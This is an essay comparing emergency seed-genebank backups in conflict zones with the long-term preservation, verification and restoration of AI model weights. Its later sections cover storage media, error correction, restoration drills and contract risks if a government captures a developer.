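Sudan shows what can happen when a country waits until war has started to send most of its duplicate seed abroad. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army, took Wad Medani in December 2023, and the national genebank's staff fled. The RSF then refused to let them in, according to Global Issues' *Seeds of Survival, Amid Conflict Sudan Is Saving Its Agricultural Future* (2025). After the army recaptured the city in January 2025, staff found that looters had taken the 35 freezers, along with computers and servers, torn open foil packets and scattered the seed over the floor.

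The looters evidently wanted the freezers more than the seed. Something similar may have happened at Tel Hadya, where the machinery was also worth far more on the black market than old barley seed. The seed on the floor may still have been alive, but nobody knows what a sample is or where it came from once it has lost its label and been mixed with others. Losing the servers probably made it harder to work out what was missing.

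A second genebank, in El Obeid, held copies of most of the collection. Some staff regrouped there and put in solar panels to keep the freezers running. Because the RSF threatened El Obeid too, they prepared more than 2,000 samples for Svalbard. Middle East Eye's *From el-Obeid to the Arctic* describes the journey. The truck driver loaded the seed first and piled his other cargo on top to hide it. He travelled without genebank staff and took back roads for more than ten days to reach Port Sudan. The national postal service still worked there, so the seed left the country as three boxes of ordinary mail.

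The money came from the Emergency Reserve for Genebanks, which the Crop Trust and the Plant Treaty's secretariat set up in 2021. Crop Trust's *Sudan's National Genebank Begins Rebuilding as Famine Threatens* (2025) calls it the world's first fund for genebanks under threat. The fund did not exist when ICARDA packed its last boxes in Aleppo. NordGen's technicians repacked some of the samples, and the seed entered the vault on 25 February 2025.

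It is unclear how much of Sudan's collection is now in the Svalbard vault. In NordGen's *Dedicated genebank staff saves Sudan seeds amid civil war*, the genebank's director, Ali Zakaria Babiker, says more than 25%, which would be over 4,250 samples. Middle East Eye found only 1,884 samples listed on the vault's website, or about 11%. That count may cover only the 2025 deposit, because the website lists 15 species for those samples and the Crop Trust gives the same number for the 2025 shipment alone. Sudan also deposited seeds in 2019, so Babiker could be right if that first shipment was large enough.

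In March 2025 the genebank was still sorting through the damage at Wad Medani, with power cuts that often lasted more than 12 hours a day. It planned to test the surviving seed for germination before regrowing any of it, and needed new freezers first. The copies in El Obeid are the best hope for most of the collection. The late rescue also accounted for a much larger share of the seed saved than ICARDA's last two shipments from Aleppo had.

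### Hebron and Gaza

On 31 July 2025 Israeli forces bulldozed part of a seed bank in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The seed bank belongs to the Union of Agricultural Work Committees, a Palestinian farming organisation. Global Voices' *Israel destroys Palestine’s last surviving seed bank* (2025) gives its size as over 70 varieties, many of which no longer exist elsewhere in Palestine, according to the union's director. *A devastating attack on Palestinian seed and food sovereignty*, from the British charity The Gaia Foundation, gives the number as more than 50.

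Global Voices and The Gaia Foundation both report that bulldozers hit the seed bank's multiplication unit, including its irrigation network, monitoring systems and equipment for reproducing seed. Their broader claims, that Israel destroyed the seed bank itself (in the Global Voices headline) and that the army bulldozed it (in The Gaia Foundation's opening), go further than these details. Neither article says how many varieties were lost. The damage is still serious, because a seed bank that can't grow fresh seed can't supply farmers or replace its stock as it ages.

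*Wettlauf um Saatgut* (Pearce, 2026) reports that the union had sent its first samples to Svalbard nine months earlier, in October 2024. Jensen (2025), a Norwegian blogger who reposted an article from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, gives the number as 21 varieties of vegetables, legumes and herbs, which would be 30% of a collection of 70. If the union needs those seeds, it will first have to rebuild a place to sow them.

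In Gaza, the war that began in October 2023 destroyed the Al Qarara Seed Bank and many of its varieties. The Straits Times' *'Ray of hope'* reported in August 2026 that the bank's managers have started again with plastic tubs and sacks in a tent. The article mentions no copies abroad. The bank lends seed to farmers it trusts, so some varieties may have survived on farms, but only 3% of Gaza's cropland is still accessible and undamaged.

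### Iraq and Afghanistan

Looters emptied Iraq's seed bank after the American invasion in 2003, and Syria Direct reports that thousands of heirloom seeds were lost. In Afghanistan, looters struck in Ghazni and Jalalabad in 2002, and some of the seed was later recovered. Neither account gives the share of the seed that had copies in another country.

Earth Island Journal says the recovered Afghan seed went to Abu Ghraib in Iraq, then in secret to Tel Hadya, and eventually to Svalbard. That route is hard to believe because Iraq was an unlikely refuge on the eve of an invasion. The article also wrongly says that seed leaves the vault only when all other copies are gone. It probably merges two separate collections, both linked to ICARDA. If ICARDA did hold copies from either country, they were among the seed it had to rescue a decade later. Without an inventory from before the looting, nobody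 can tell what share of either collection survived.

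## Storing model weights for decades

A single tape cartridge can hold the weights of a very large AI model, and a tape drive can write them in about an hour and a half. The storage space is also cheap. It is harder to make sure that someone can still read the files in thirty years and that no single accident or decision can destroy every copy.

### How large the files are

Developers usually call the weights "parameters" when they count them. Eight bits (ones and zeros) make a byte, so the size of the files is:

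bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The weights of Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral AI, have been free to download since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists a total of 1.05 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 1.05 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 2.1 trillion bytes, or 2.1 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits each, they take up 1.05 TB.

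Mistral AI also gives a much smaller number, 52 billion "active" parameters. The model contains 128 sub-networks, called experts, and uses only four of them plus a shared one at each step of the calculation. This reduces computing time but not storage, because the next step may need a different four. Storage for 52 billion parameters would hold only about a twentieth of the model.

Storing the weights at 8 bits rounds them and permanently loses detail. The owner of a 16-bit copy can always make an 8-bit one later, so a reserve should keep the most precise version the developer has. Mistral AI also offers a compressed version for Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, but it would be a poor choice as the only copy because it suits one generation of hardware.

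### Disk, tape, film and glass

The table compares four media for storing one copy of the model at 16 bits per weight. Prices exclude the machine that reads the medium.

| Medium | Capacity of one unit | Claimed lifetime | Price per TB | Equipment for reading | Units for 2.1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | Up to 40 TB | Doubtful beyond 10 years | About $15 in 2025, more since | Ordinary computer | 1 |
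| LTO-10 tape | 30 or 40 TB | Up to 30 years | About $10 | LTO-10 tape drive | 1 |
| Archival film | 0.12 TB | 500 to 1,000 years | Not published | Scanner or camera, computer, decoder | 18 |
| Glass | 2 or 4.8 TB | Over 10,000 years | Not yet on sale | Microscope, computer, decoder | 2 or 1 |

The disk price comes from Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*, who divided the industry's revenue by the capacity it sold. At that price, disk space for the model cost about $32 in 2025. It costs more now because AI companies are buying so much storage. Qualstar, a storage vendor, cites a rise of roughly 35% in contract prices between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The disk space would still be a tiny part of the $10,000 that the forum post *Proof of retention* estimated for keeping a model for thirty years.

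Lauhoff and Shahidi price tape at only $2 per TB, but that assumes the tape drive compresses the data. The consortium behind the tape format assumes a compression ratio of 2.5 to 1. Trained weights have few patterns that a compression program can use, so they would probably shrink much less. The dealer Backupworks lists a 30 TB cartridge at $295 in *Tape Media*, or about $10 per TB uncompressed.

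The lifetimes for disk and tape are based on different kinds of evidence. APTrust's *Exploring Trends in Archival Storage* (2025), which summarizes a US National Academies report, says that keeping data on disk for more than ten years may require specially engineered drives. The tape figure comes from a manufacturer, HPE, whose warranty covers up to 30 years of archival life if the owner follows its storage conditions.

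Researchers estimate how long film and glass will last by heating samples to speed up decay, then calculating how long the same decay would take at normal temperatures. The method works only if heating causes the same kind of damage as ageing, and it doesn't account for floods, fires or careless handling. StorageNewsletter reports that two laboratories, one Norwegian and one American, certified a 500-year life for the film made by Piql, a Norwegian company. Piql now claims more than 1,000 years, based on longer tests. The 500-year figure is safer because independent laboratories certified it.

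A medium also becomes useless when nobody has a machine to read it. The LTO Program's *LTO-10® TECHNOLOGY* says that the newest tape drives cannot read or write any older cartridge, and that such a break in compatibility tends to happen every two or three generations. Someone who stores a tape for thirty years must therefore keep a working drive with it or copy the data to newer tape along the way. Copying is more reliable, since a stored drive could also fail.

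Flash memory, the kind in phones and laptops, is a bad choice for a copy that sits on a shelf. Its cells slowly leak the electric charge that stores the data, so a machine has to read and rewrite them regularly. In *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, Rosenthal (2026) thinks archives that stay powered should still consider flash, but he admits he is biased because he proposed something similar fifteen years ago. Flash cost almost $70 per TB in 2025, more than four times as much as disk.

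Glass storage would last longest, but it is not yet on sale. Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to make marks inside a glass plate, and reads them with a microscope. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* reports 4.8 TB in a plate 12 cm square and 2 mm thick, with 301 layers of data. A cheaper version uses borosilicate, the glass in kitchen cookware, but holds only 2 TB, slightly too little for the 16-bit model. Writing is also slow. One copy would take about three days at the 65.9 million bits per second that Nature Asia gives for the system. Black (2026), the project's director, says in *Project Silica* that the research ended in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

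Lauhoff and Shahidi expect no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash within ten years. They work for IBM's tape business, so they have reason to favour tape, but its rivals have struggled commercially, and one optical format for archives, OD-3, disappeared in 2023.

Claims that a storage medium will last a thousand or ten thousand years probably matter little for a reserve of model weights, because a society that had lost the ability to build tape drives could hardly run a trillion-parameter model. Film helps in the more ordinary case where computers still work but the right tape drive is no longer made. The sensible arrangement is probably tape or disk that someone renews every few years, with film as a last resort for an owner who fears a long gap in funding or access.

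### The data archives already in Svalbard

In 2017, Piql and the Norwegian state's mining company opened the Arctic World Archive in an old coal mine near the Seed Vault. It became an independent non-profit foundation in 2025. Customers pay to store film there, whereas the Seed Vault is free for depositors. The BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* reports more than 100 deposits from over 30 countries, including manuscripts from the Vatican Library and 3D scans of the Taj Mahal. More than 25 organisations, including UNESCO, took part in the largest deposit so far, in February 2026.

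Piql stores data as tiny grey dots on 35 mm film. According to Piql's *BEHIND OUR SERVICES*, each dot has one of four shades, and each frame has 8 million dots. A dot can therefore store two bits, and a frame 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes. A reel has about 65,000 frames, so it should hold about 130 gigabytes (GB). Piql gives the capacity as 120 GB, and rounding or error-correction data may explain the difference. Once Piql has developed the film, nobody can change what is on it.

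The best-known customer is GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In July 2020 it deposited 21 TB on 186 reels, an average of 113 GB per reel. GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* describes this source code archive as a snapshot of every active public project on the site on 2 February 2020. To save space, GitHub left out binary files (files that are not readable text) larger than 100 kilobytes, except from projects that at least 250 users had marked with a star. Model weights are usually large binary files, so most of those on GitHub at the time were probably left out.

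At 120 GB per reel, Mistral Large 4 would need 18 reels at 16 bits per weight or 9 at 8 bits. At the density GitHub achieved, it would need 19 or 10 reels. Piql's storage boxes are 48 mm thick, so 18 of them would make a stack 86 cm high. GitHub's deposit was ten times as large as the 16-bit model, so the archive could evidently handle that much data.

Piql sells a 200 kg machine that reads the film at up to 24 megabytes per second. At that speed, reading the whole model would take about a day, plus the time to change reels. An LTO-10 drive could read the same data from tape in an hour and a half.

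The film can be read without Piql's machine. Every reel in the Code Vault carries a guide in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish that a person can read under magnification. Piql also prints the decoder's source code and the file specifications on each film. According to Piql's *Getting physical scans into a digital format*, the reader photographs every frame, numbers the frames in order from zero at the marked starting frame, and runs the decoding program on the pictures. The 16-bit model would require more than a million photographs. Unpacking the data still takes a computer, as PC Gamer's *GitHub has a copy of every open source project in its database* notes.

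SMPTE, an association of film and television engineers, describes how Piql's system restores a file by decoding each frame, joining the pieces and comparing checksums. But GitHub's accounts of the Code Vault mention no test of taking a reel out of the mine and rebuilding a project from it. In a convincing test, people from outside Piql would do this with a reel that had been there for several years, using only the printed guide. The Seed Vault had a trial of this kind when ICARDA made its withdrawals.

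Anyone who got hold of the reels could use the printed instructions to decode them, so the developer of a closed model would have to encrypt the weights before sending them to Piql. The encryption key would then need to be stored elsewhere and last as long as the film.

### Finding damage and repairing it

A checksum shows that a file has changed but can't restore it. To make repairs possible, a storage program adds spare blocks calculated from the data.

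Suppose a small file consists of three blocks with the values 4, 7 and 2. The program stores their sum, 13, as a spare fourth block. Years later the blocks read 4, 9 and 2, which add up to 15. The mismatch shows that there is an error, but not which block contains it. If the program also stored a checksum for each block, the second block fails its check. The program then discards that block and calculates the original value from the others: 13 − 4 − 2 = 7.

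One spare block is not enough to restore two damaged ones, because many pairs of numbers could make up the difference. Storage systems therefore use codes with several spares. Reed–Solomon codes are one common family. If a file is stored as 18 data blocks and three spares, a program can rebuild it from any 18 of the 21. Piql's decoder uses Reed–Solomon and two other kinds of error correction to correct errors caused by scratches and stains on the film. An owner could apply the same idea to whole reels, adding three spare reels to the 18 that hold the model, so that the model would survive the loss of any three.

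The owner should store the checksums separately from the files. Otherwise, someone who replaced the weights with an altered version could replace the checksums too. Separate storage is easy because a standard checksum is 64 characters long, however large the file is, and fits on a sheet of paper.

Model weights are much easier to check than seed. A germination test uses up some of the seeds in a packet, but reading a file doesn't change it, so a host could check the weights every month. The host doesn't need to know what the files contain, because encrypted files have checksums too. Weights can also be copied repeatedly without harm, as long as someone checks each copy.

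Damage to files is easier to miss, though, if nobody checks them. A genebank can judge its seed in Svalbard by testing seed from the same harvest at home, but testing a tape at home reveals little about another cartridge abroad, which may have got damp or had a fault from the start. Seed also tends to die gradually, so a packet with 15% of its seeds dead can still restart the accession. Error correction on files hides all damage up to a limit, beyond which whole blocks become unreadable. Even one wrong bit can matter, because in a common 16-bit format it can turn a weight of 0.5 into a number with 39 digits.

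When there are several copies of a model, regular checks make losing it much less likely. Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. If nobody checks them for thirty years, each copy has a 26% chance of failing, and the chance that all three fail is 0.26³, or about 1.8%. If the owner checks every year and replaces any bad copy from a good one, the model is lost only if all three fail in the same year. The chance of that over thirty years is about 30 × 0.01³, or 0.003%. The 1% rate is invented, but any low failure rate would give a similar contrast.

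### Why more sites may add little safety

The last calculation assumed that the copies fail independently. Often they don't, because one event can destroy them all. Suppose there are n sites and a shared cause destroys every copy with probability c. If it doesn't happen, which has probability 1 − c, each site still fails on its own with probability p, and all of them fail with probability pⁿ. The chance of losing everything is therefore:

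total loss = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With p = 0.1, n = 3 and c = 0.05, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%. Without the shared cause, it would be 0.1%. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities for stored weights. The table keeps p at 0.1 and varies n and c.

| Sites | No shared cause | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
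| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |

A second site reduces the risk a lot in every column. If c is 0.05, going from three sites to ten reduces it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, because extra sites can't bring the risk below c. With three sites, reducing c from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the risk from 5.1% to 1.1%. The formula assumes that the shared cause destroys either every copy or none, whereas a real event might destroy two copies out of three.

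Many of the problems that could ruin every copy of a file at once have nothing to do with where the copies are stored. A laboratory could send out a file that was already corrupt, along with a checksum computed from it, and the copies at every site would pass the check. Genebanks have a similar problem when a curator mislabels a sample, because the backups carry the wrong label too. Someone with a stolen administrator's password could delete every copy that is online. A bankrupt owner would stop paying all its hosts at about the same time. If there is only one encryption key, losing it would make every copy useless.

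Each cause of loss needs its own remedy, and none of the remedies requires many sites. Loading and testing the model from the finished archive file before sending out copies would catch a corrupt original. An intruder on the network can't delete a tape on a shelf or rewrite film. Using more than one medium protects against a fault in a particular product, and money set aside would fund the hosts if the owner failed.

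GitHub's programme has this kind of variety. Besides storing film in Svalbard, it works with the Internet Archive and Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, to keep online backups. GitHub (2020) also gave film to libraries in Oxford, Alexandria and Stanford, but those reels hold only a selection called "Greatest Hits". Most projects in the snapshot therefore have only one film copy, in the Svalbard mine.

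Each additional site gives thieves another place to steal closed weights. If a thief has a 2% chance of success at each site, again an invented figure, the chance of at least one theft is 2% with one site, 5.9% with three and 18% with ten. Genebanks don't face this problem because they give their seed away. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret would do better with two or three copies stored under quite different arrangements than with ten stored under similar ones.

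## Running a stored model again

Just as ICARDA needed fields, cages and staff to regrow its seeds, anyone running a stored model again needs machines, software that fits those machines, and people who understand both. A barley landrace will probably grow in the Bekaa valley in 2050 much as it did in 1980. A well-kept weights file will also be unchanged, but the chips and programs that once ran it will probably be long out of use.

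### From files to a working model

The table lists what a large language model needs to run. Accelerators are chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do many multiplications at once.

| Part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | Only new training can produce a similar model |
| Configuration | Gives the number and size of the model's layers | The software can't tell where each weight belongs |
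| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbers and back | The model gets the wrong numbers and may answer nonsense |
| Inference code | Carries out the calculation | Someone has to rewrite it |
| Drivers | Connect the operating system to the accelerators | The software finds no accelerators |
| Accelerators | Do the multiplications | The model runs very slowly, or not at all |
| Power and cooling | Keep the servers on | The servers shut down |
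| Operators | Install, check and repair the system | Faults stay unnoticed or unrepaired |

A missing part doesn't always cause an obvious failure. Prem AI's *How to Self-Host Mistral Large 3*, a guide to Mistral AI's previous large model, warns that without the right tokenizer library the software falls back to a default tokenizer. This breaks tool calling, so the model can no longer ask another program to run a search, for example. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) describes a similar fault in the newer model, in which ordinary text comes out properly but tool calls fail because the software uses the wrong program to pick them out. Its writer had not run the model, so the warning is plausible but untested. If it is right, someone who restored the model and got sensible answers to a few questions could wrongly conclude that everything worked.

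The inference code can cause the same kind of problem. Many people run Mistral's models with vLLM, a free program for serving language models. Spheron, a cloud company, says older versions may fail to load Large 3 or give incorrect outputs. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives 0.11.0 as the minimum version, while Mistral's description of the model gives 1.12.0. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, and today anyone can check by running the model. In thirty years the right version may be hard to find, so a deposit should contain the exact software that the developer used.

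Developers can pack most of that software into a container, a single package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. vLLM has a container made for Large 4. The driver stays outside the container because it has to match the machine, so Red Hat's instructions for Large 3 include a check that the container can access the accelerators before the model starts. The instructions refer to a container in Red Hat's online registry and a set of weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. This is convenient as long as both sites exist, but a reserve meant for war or seizure would have to work offline.

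### Hardware for a model with 1.05 trillion weights

The accelerators have to hold all the weights in memory for the model to run at a useful speed. For Mistral Large 4, that is 2.1 TB at 16 bits per weight or 1.05 TB at 8 bits. The minimum number of accelerators is:

accelerators = size of the weights ÷ memory of one accelerator, rounded up

Nvidia's H200, for example, has 141 GB of memory. At 8 bits the model needs 1,050 ÷ 141 = 7.4, so eight of them.

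The model also needs working memory. For every word fragment in a conversation, the software stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Mistral (2024) put the memory needed for an earlier model with 123 billion weights at 297 GB. The weights alone take 246 GB at 16 bits each, so the company allowed about a fifth extra. The last two columns of the table apply the same allowance to Large 4, using the memory sizes in Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026).

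| Accelerator | Memory of one | Number for weights at 8 bits | Number for weights at 16 bits | Servers of eight, 8 bits plus a fifth | Servers of eight, 16 bits plus a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 6 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 263 GB | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| AMD MI350X | 288 GB | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

A fifth is only a rule of thumb. One user with short questions would need less, and many users with very long documents would need far more. The estimates fit practice fairly well. According to Digital Matters, vLLM's guide spreads the 8-bit model over two servers of H200s, because on one server the weights would take up about 137 GB of each chip's 141 GB. The guide runs the same version on one server of B300s or MI350Xs. It confirms only a 4-bit version on one server of B200s, so the table's 8-bit figure for that chip is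 untested.

Someone restoring Large 4 from the public files would have no reason to use the 16-bit columns. Mistral's main release is at 8 bits, and volunteers made the 2.1 TB file from it by rewriting each weight in 16 bits, which can't restore lost detail. If a more precise original exists, only Mistral can deposit it.

Renting the hardware costs far more than storing the files. Digital Matters calculates that a rented server would have to produce 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, day and night, to cover its rent at Mistral's price of $2.10 per million tokens. That implies a rent of about $3,100 a day, or $92,500 a month. The roughly $10,000 estimated earlier for storing a model for thirty years would pay this rent for a little over three days.

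A much cheaper machine is enough to show that a copy works. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that Large 4 ran on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory at about 15 tokens a second, fast enough for one person to read along. The weights had to be heavily compressed to fit, to roughly 2 bits each. When the French site Mac4Ever looked in autumn 2026, Mistral AI had published no measurement of what is lost in such compression. A machine like this would let a court or a university study the model, but it could not serve thousands of staff at a ministry.

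Electricity is probably a smaller obstacle. NVIDIA claims that its large GB200 system produces more than 5 million tokens per second per megawatt with Large 3, with each user receiving 40 tokens per second. At that rate, one megawatt would serve 125,000 people at once, or 8 watts each. This is the manufacturer's best case, and a single server with a few users would need much more power per person. Very few suppliers make the accelerators, so a government that controls their export could block a restoration without interfering with the weights.

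### Running, adapting and replacing a model

Breeders can use a regrown barley accession to produce new varieties. Model weights are less versatile, so what the owner should deposit depends on what they want to do with the model once it is running again.

| Aim | What the deposit must hold |
|---|---|
| Run the old model | Weights, configuration, tokenizer, inference code with all its libraries, drivers, operating instructions, test questions with their correct outputs |
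| Adapt it to new tasks | All of the above, the most precise weights, the base version, code for further training, examples of suitable training data, evaluation sets |
| Train a successor | All of the above, the full training data and the code that cleaned it, training code, settings, logs, saved intermediate versions, and access to people who know the undocumented parts |

A deposit for running the old model is fairly small and covers the most urgent need, restoring a service people depend on. The deposit loses value as rival models improve. Mistral (2025) marked Large 3 as superseded less than eleven months after its release, and Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* placed at least five Chinese open-weight models ahead of its replacement.

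Adapting a model means training it further on new examples, for example to handle a new country's laws. The developer's base version, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, can be a better starting point than the finished chatbot. LLM Stats' *Mistral Large 3 (675B Base)* recommends the base version for custom training. Mistral advises using the 8-bit version of Large 3 for further training rather than the less precise 4-bit one, and vLLM found that the 4-bit version did worse on long texts.

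Adapting a model also takes more memory than running it. In the usual method for adjusting every weight, the software stores the weight (2 bytes), the slope of the error (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages (8 bytes). The total is 16 bytes per weight, or 16.8 TB for Large 4, which would need eight B300 servers, not counting working memory. Most owners would probably freeze the weights and train a small add-on instead, which needs far less memory.

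Training a successor requires far more than running a stored model. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs, 475 times as many as the eight in the company's examples for running it. The training data covered more than 160 languages. The weights come without the data or the training code, and Mistral AI had not yet published its promised technical report when it released them. LLM Stats lists the training data of Large 3 as unknown. An archive of open-weight models could therefore serve the first two aims, but it would be a poor basis for the third.

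The last stages of training can change a model a great deal. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between its preview and the release of the weights, and by Mistral's own measurement, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. An owner who had deposited the preview and then lost everything else would have a noticeably weaker model and no record of how to improve it.

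Some of that knowledge may exist only in engineers' heads, such as why they threw out a batch of data or which setting made a training run collapse. Logs often don't record the reasons for what happened. ICARDA had the same difficulty with its forage plants. A developer could record interviews with its engineers and ask a few of them to agree in advance to help with a restoration, although an agreement is of little use if they are in prison or can't leave the country.

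### Evidence that old models can run again

There seems to be no published account of anyone restoring a large model from an archive copy after a long gap. The most relevant evidence comes from developers that keep retired models and from engineers who have made models run on hardware they weren't built for.

Anthropic's promise of November 2025 covers the models it releases and those it uses heavily inside the company. Anthropic says that keeping the weights would let it make past models available again. It also promised to store a report with each retired model's weights, including interviews with the model about its development and use. Mowshowitz had seen nothing comparable at other laboratories. But the published promise does not mention the inference code, the libraries or a machine to run them on. Anthropic presumably keeps much of this anyway, but a bankruptcy administrator might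 not know which parts belong together.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* dates its retirement to 5 January 2026. According to The Decoder, Anthropic then kept the model available as an exception and made no similar commitment for future models, citing costs that rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers. Opus 3 is encouraging evidence that a developer can keep an old model running with its own staff and equipment, but it provides little evidence about a cold restart because the model never went out of use for long.

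Engineers have had some success running models on unfamiliar hardware. Nvidia's 4-bit format is meant for its newer Blackwell chips, which have circuits for it, but Mistral says older chips can run the 4-bit version of Large 3 using a software fallback in vLLM. The fallback saves memory but is no faster than the 8-bit version. Volunteers also converted Large 4 to a format that runs on Apple computers within weeks of its release, and the 8-bit version runs on AMD's accelerators as well as Nvidia's. So the weights are not tied to one manufacturer, at least while the model is new and many skilled people want to use it.

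Archivists often preserve old software with emulators, programs that make a new computer imitate an old one. Emulators keep computer games from the 1980s playable. They work well because modern computers are fast enough to handle the large amount of extra computation that imitation requires. For a model that strains the best accelerators of 2026, computers would not be fast enough for a long time, and writing the emulator would also require details of the chips that manufacturers may not publish.

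Rewriting the inference code for new chips is probably more practical. The calculation is mostly multiplications and additions in a fixed order, and a clear description of a model's structure might take dozens of pages. Programmers can already study the code for open-weight models. For a closed model, the deposit might be the only source, so it should include the code, a plain-language description of the structure, and intermediate results for a few test inputs. A programmer could then compare the new code's results with the stored ones layer by layer and see where an error first appears.

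### A restoration drill

Genebanks routinely test their stored seed, and a reserve of model weights could be tested in a similar way. The drill described here is the author's proposal, and no developer or archive is known to carry it out.

Before making the deposit, the developer would run the model on a fixed set of test inputs and save the results. Once a year, a team that had not built the model would then take one copy and try to start it:

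1. Check every file against its checksum and decrypt it.
2. Install the software on a machine with no internet connection, using only what is in the deposit.
3. Run the test inputs, including long documents, images and tool calls.
4. Compare the results with the saved ones, and write down everything that was missing or unclear.
5. Correct the deposit at every site, and repeat the steps that failed.

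Every few years the team should try running the stored model on a newer generation of accelerators. If it no longer runs, the team still has time to adapt the code while the old machines work and some of the original engineers are available.

ICARDA resows cultivated cereals once viability falls below 85% of its initial level, but different parts of the drill would need different thresholds. A tokenizer must turn each test sentence into exactly the same numbers as before, because even a small difference means something is wrong. The model's own results need some tolerance, because different chips add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, which may shift the probabilities for the next token a little. The team should compare those probabilities rather than finished answers, since one different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

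The number of test inputs determines which faults the drill can find. If a fault affects one input in a hundred, 300 inputs chosen at random have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of revealing it. With 50 inputs the chance is about 39%. A rare feature such as tool calling needs its own set of inputs, because a random selection might include very few that use it.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post on LessWrong suggested a simpler version of this idea, in which developers restart old models from time to time for the models' own sake. Another expected this to cost almost as much as running them permanently. A third disagreed, arguing that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, but thought restarts would cost more if the old software was hard to install. The rental figures for Large 4 support the third reader. Running it one day a year for thirty years would cost about $92,500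 at current prices, the same as a month of continuous service. Staff time would probably cost more than the machines, especially in the first drill, when the team would find most of the gaps.

The main objection to drills with closed weights is that someone must decrypt the files each time, which creates an opportunity to steal them. A developer could copy the vault's boxes of test seed by supplying a dummy model with the same structure but worthless weights. The host's staff could practise the whole procedure on the dummy every year and verify only the checksums of the real files. The developer would still have to test the real model before depositing it, and perhaps once a decade after that under guard, because a dummy can't reveal a lost encryption key or a faulty original.

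## Who could deposit, withhold and reclaim model weights

A reserve whose files pass every check can still fail if the wrong people control it. ICARDA largely avoided this problem because the people who could sign for its seed were outside Syria by the time it needed any back. A developer under an entrenched government might instead keep its buildings while its managers take orders from that government. Under the Seed Vault's contract, the reserve would then go to the government it should guard against. No developer seems to have signed such a contract for model weights, so applying its terms to them is an inference.

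### A developer under orders

ICARDA lost a site but remained the same institute, so NordGen had no reason to doubt who was asking for the boxes. The duplicate seed in Svalbard also threatened nobody, and there is no sign that any party to the war tried to destroy it.

Suppose instead that a government has made itself almost impossible to remove and wants to be the only holder of a powerful model. It could order the developer's chief executive to request the return of the weights stored in a vault abroad. The standard contract of the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food requires no reason for a withdrawal, so a host using the same terms would return the weights, and the government would get the last copy outside its control.

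Clause 3.3 also lets a depositor tell the ministry that it wants its material neither kept nor returned, and the ministry then disposes of it. This makes sense for seed that is too old to be worth shipping. For weights, it would let a captured developer have the reserve copy destroyed by sending one letter, and the clause sets no minimum wait.

The agreement has no term on notices signed under threat. Norwegian contract law can set aside a declaration made under duress, but somebody would have to tell the ministry about the threat and prove it. An order under a valid statute might not count as duress.

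A government can quickly restrict who has access to a developer's models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company disabled both models for all customers the same day. According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

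The order remained secret. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), its most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, in a notice that Willison (2026) quotes from Anthropic. A few days earlier, the department had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to Digital Journal's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026).

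The order restricted access but was not a seizure. It lasted 18 days under a government that faces elections, and nobody is reported to have demanded the weights. But a foreign host could not have read the order, and might not have known whether a letter from the developer was voluntary. An order with the same scope would also have stopped a foreign host's staff from running a restoration drill.

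### How the contract's other terms would work

Clause 4.1 lets the ministry give a deposit to the depositor's "successor in title". An entrenched government could meet that condition by nationalising the developer or forcing it to merge with a state company. The government's opponents would have no claim, because they never owned the developer. They could ask for the reserve only after the government had fallen and a court or a new law had given them the company. By then the government might have had years to empty the reserve.

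A captured developer could also get its weights back if the host ended the deposit. Norway has the right to do this if its policy on the vault changes, and a stronger state could press for such a change, for example by threatening trade or defence cooperation. The ministry would then return the weights and pay for the shipping, without either side breaking the contract.

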